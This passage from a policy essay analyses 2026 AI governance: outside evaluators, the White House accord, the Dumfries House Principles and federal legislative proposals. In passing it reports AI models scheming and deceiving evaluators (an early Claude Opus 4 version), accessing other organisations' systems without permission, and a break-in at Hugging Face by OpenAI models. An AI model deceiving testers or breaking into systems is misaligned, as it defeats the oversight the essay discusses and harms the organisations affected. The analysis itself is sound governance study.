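| Independence | Cannot own shares in the client, which pays the fee | Paid by the client, but owes its first duty to public safety | Depends on each company's rules |
| Standards | Published and binding | Building codes and state rules | None agreed |
| Liability | Investors can sue over a false prospectus that includes the audit | Clients and victims can sue for negligence | No special liability |
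| Loss of licence | Yes | Yes | No licence to lose |
| Effect of refusing approval | A listed company cannot file proper annual accounts | A builder usually cannot get a permit | The company can still release the model |

The last row matters most for frontier models. Under Anthropic's policy of February 2026, outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, but the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report without waiting for them. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each model, so a damning review could also arrive after the model was on sale. Outside review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, and Anthropic's models now appear to have reached that level of capability.

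Bad findings can still influence a company. In 2025 Apollo Research found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the system card and released a later version after more training. Because Anthropic was still developing the model, following the advice did not require it to withhold a finished product. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It suggests that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute in public, which would at least make bad results harder to ignore.

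In November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress require testing, audits and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. A law could stop a company from ending that access when it disliked the findings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. This liability would give a company a financial reason to take an evaluator's warning seriously, since a victim's lawyer could use the warning as evidence. But it would not make evaluators answerable for careless reports the way auditors are.

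### Safety staff against product goals

The third prediction was that staff who enforce safety promises would lose conflicts with product goals. The clearest support comes from before the Hugging Face incident, when executives set aside a warning about monitoring and gave the release schedule as their reason. The end of the Superalignment team also fits the prediction. The October 2026 dismissals are weaker evidence because OpenAI may have had a genuine security complaint.

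However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it failed alignment tests. This comes close to the counter-example specified in the prediction, a launch that safety staff stopped while keeping their authority. Outsiders do not know whether Saachi Jain, the safety chief, had to overrule anyone or whether Altman already agreed. The decision came two months after the break-in, when ignoring such results would have been much riskier for the company. Safety staff seem to have more influence after an accident than before one, and the prediction remains largely right about early warnings.

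The new outside checks make such warnings harder to suppress. If METR's staff had been working inside OpenAI in the spring of 2026, the two employees could have told them about the monitoring, and METR might have made the problem public before the break-in. But the employees would have needed to feel safe talking to METR, and OpenAI has since dismissed a researcher who says he was fired for how he talked to METR.

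## The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles of late 2026

In September 2026 six American companies promised President Trump that they would have outside auditors check their safety work. In December several of the same companies helped launch a list of ten values for AI at Buckingham Palace. The September text sets out procedures, while the December one looks much like the ethics principles of 2019. Both are voluntary and appeared while politicians were arguing about binding rules, so they provide a test of the fourth prediction, that companies would offer pledges in place of law.

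### Four layers of control

The September accord has two names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The first name uses the term that Trump ordered federal agencies, on the same day, to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, among the first seven companies to make commitments to the White House in 2023, did not.

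The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways.
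2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies have used similar arrangements for decades. Stelling and colleagues had found that governance was the area where AI companies could improve most by copying one another, and the accord addresses that weakness. Its terms on outside checks also go further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to explain what part outsiders played.

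None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a promise to withhold a dangerous model. If an auditor found that the controls had failed, the company would be expected to repair them but could keep selling the model in the meantime. The promise about hacking is the most demanding part, because another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would plainly breach it. Mascellino connects the promise's wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

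The accord has no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken pledge as consumer deception.

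### Deadlines without penalties

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
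- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. They are little help in judging quality. The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and it doesn't define what makes an auditor independent or what the minimum standards should contain, among other key terms. A company could write undemanding standards and pay an auditor to confirm that it meets them. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN called for rules for auditors themselves in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argued that without a credible market for audits, careless auditors will undercut those who do the work properly.

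OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with outside evaluators when the White House announced the dates, so they need to do little to meet the December deadline. The deadline will be a better test of the other four signatories.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The decision may fall to the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Its time runs out in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline,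 so it could still recommend a penalty.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks with the participants and published it on 4 December. The King said the question of responsible AI development had by then become "even more acute" (The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026)).

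It is unclear how far the companies have committed themselves to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies only as participants, and quotes OpenAI's George Osborne welcoming the result. A company accused of ignoring a principle could therefore say that it took part in the discussion but never promised to follow the principles.

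The table lists the ten principles beside the OECD principles that governments adopted in 2019. The ten are shortened from the list in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

| Dumfries House, 2026 | Nearest OECD text, 2019 | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | AI should benefit people and the planet | A hope has become a claim |
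| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | Robustness, security and safety | Attention to the most capable models |
| AI must serve people and the environment | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Very little |
| Power should not be unaccountable | Accountability | Concern about who holds power |
| Humans stay accountable where stakes are ultimate | Accountability; human-centred values | A focus on the gravest decisions |
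| The principles cover the physical and digital worlds | The definition of AI, which covers "real or virtual environments" | Very little |
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Transparency; robustness, security and safety | Honesty |
| Benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | Inclusive growth; fairness | Burdens |
| AI should create more fulfilling work | Advice to governments on skills and jobs | An aim for AI itself |
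| AI should widen access to education | Advice to governments on skills | Emphasis on young and disadvantaged people |

Most of the list repeats the OECD's, and the additions reflect what changed in the seven years between them. In 2019 the OECD had little reason to ask for honesty from software that mostly sorted and predicted, but today's models can deceive the people testing them. "Burdens" includes the effects of data centres, which have provoked opposition from people living nearby. The reference to the frontier addresses the main concern of the later commitments, but only by calling for prudence. None of the ten headings mentions privacy or discrimination, two of the chief concerns of 2019.

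The headings contain no triggers, dates or required actions, but each is followed by "practical implications", some of which are more specific. For example, Thesis9 reports that the drafters want people to be able to appeal to a human wherever AI contributes to the most serious decisions, such as those on medical treatment, court cases, schooling or security. An outsider could check whether a hospital or court offers such an appeal. The idea is not new, though, and Colorado will require something similar by law from January 2027. Other implications are that children and vulnerable adults should have particular protection from manipulation by AI, and that data centre projects may not last if developers do not consult local communities.

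*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the principles offer values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their choices. Ditchley did not intend them as a system of regulation, and no organisation checks whether the companies respect them. Thesis9 suggests, more modestly, that campaigners and journalists can quote the text against a company whose products contradict it. Critics could do the same with the principles of 2018 and 2019, but Google still dropped its promise on weapons. The first prediction, that the texts will be too vague to breach, holds for almost all of the Dumfries list but less well for the accord, at least now that the accord has dates.

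### Federal bills and pre-emption

American legislators considered several proposals for binding rules in 2026. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act. On the day the companies signed the accord, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews of frontier models mandatory. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and the accord as a stopgap. Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and he called consensus "elusive".

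At the White House event, the vice president praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Members of Congress had also tried to pre-empt state AI laws with a federal rule, but the states were still legislating. Unlike forestalling, pre-emption can cancel a law a state has already passed. A company might want both, or might accept a federal law mainly to remove the state ones.

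### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI proposed a national law on 2 June 2026. Congress would adopt the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI cites the voluntary White House commitments as building blocks for such a system. It was therefore using earlier pledges to argue for a law, contrary to what the forestalling theory would suggest.

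The details are less demanding. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that analysed the blueprint clause by clause, points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The evaluation would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model. OpenAI also accepts liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules, but only as a general principle.

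A larger problem could arise if state laws end before the federal system works. Congress can override state laws as soon as it passes a statute, but the federal system might take years to build because there are no reliable tests yet for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and no body of certified assessors. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying pre-emption until CAISI is ready. The Institute for Security and Technology also finds key terms in the blueprint unclear, including "critical safety incident", and points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

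Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic went further by proposing a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block a model that failed or order its withdrawal. In November, Amodei went further still with an outline for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

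| | White House accord | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Federal law | Federal law |
| Main evaluator | An auditor that the company hires | CAISI | Government testing, with auditors and embedded evaluators |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The government can block or reverse it |
| Self-improving AI | Not mentioned | CAISI measures it | Speed limits |

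Both companies want more than the accord requires. Anthropic's proposals are also stricter than its own safety policy, which allows it to release a model whose risk it has judged unacceptable. OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because a federal law that copied the three state laws and added compulsory testing would be at least as strict as any of them today but would also prevent states from going further. Governor Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 included a power to shut down dangerous models, which OpenAI's blueprint does not give even to the federal evaluator.

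A company also risks little by supporting general principles while the president opposes legislation. How it acts on particular bills is better evidence. Anthropic supported SB 53 before California passed it, while OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, after its own models had broken into Hugging Face and two months after it had proposed that Congress override such laws.

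### The case for voluntary standards

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is probably the best argument for this view. If the signatories meet their deadlines, all six will have outside auditors three months after signing, whereas a federal law could take years to pass and more to implement. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as they learn what works, which matters because there is no agreed way to measure some of the main risks. Trump gave a cruder version of the argument, saying that models were too complex for an outsider to inspect easily, but the accord itself calls for outside auditors,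 which rather undermines his claim.

Amodei describes another way voluntary standards can spread. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence. The approach also works best for practices that rivals can adopt cheaply. Amodei still concluded that the industry needs legislation.

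Critics of the accord doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so is expensive. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries principles but argued that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also criticised governments for courting companies that were warning about their own products.

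The accord's strengths and its critics' concerns are easier to reconcile than this dispute suggests. A voluntary audit can begin before Congress agrees on a law, and its results might help legislators write a better one. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn their measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". The critics' objection is stronger against anyone who treats the accord as a reason not to legislate.

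### Did the pledges hold back a law?

The accord looks more like a result of the lack of a compulsory review law than a cause of it. The bill for such a law failed on 29 September, the same day that companies promised voluntary audits. That timing seems to fit the forestalling model, but it does not show that the accord reduced support for the bill. Trump already opposed such laws, and Johnson blamed a lack of consensus. Thomas Lyon has warned that governments often sponsor voluntary programmes because no stronger measure is available, which applies here.

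The accord also did little to reduce the demand for regulation. Within eight weeks, California had sued OpenAI and Newsom had published his recommendations for compulsory oversight. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international "guardrails" and warned that waiting for the November 2027 G20 summit would be too slow, although his government had been involved in the King's initiative. On the day Ditchley published the principles, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates urged Congress to create a separate AI regulator.

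Trump's opposition to legislation may weaken the accord more than the accord weakens support for legislation. Unenforceable agreements depend on a credible threat of law, as Glachant's model suggested. A president who rules out a law removes much of that threat, so companies have less to lose by missing the January deadline.

The fourth prediction therefore fits the administration better than it fits Anthropic, whose public proposals are far stricter than the pledge it signed. OpenAI also asked for binding rules, but it demanded that they pre-empt state laws, which could leave the public with less protection than the states would have provided. Democrats will lead Congress from January 2027, so both companies will probably have to support or oppose actual bills, although Trump could veto any that pass.
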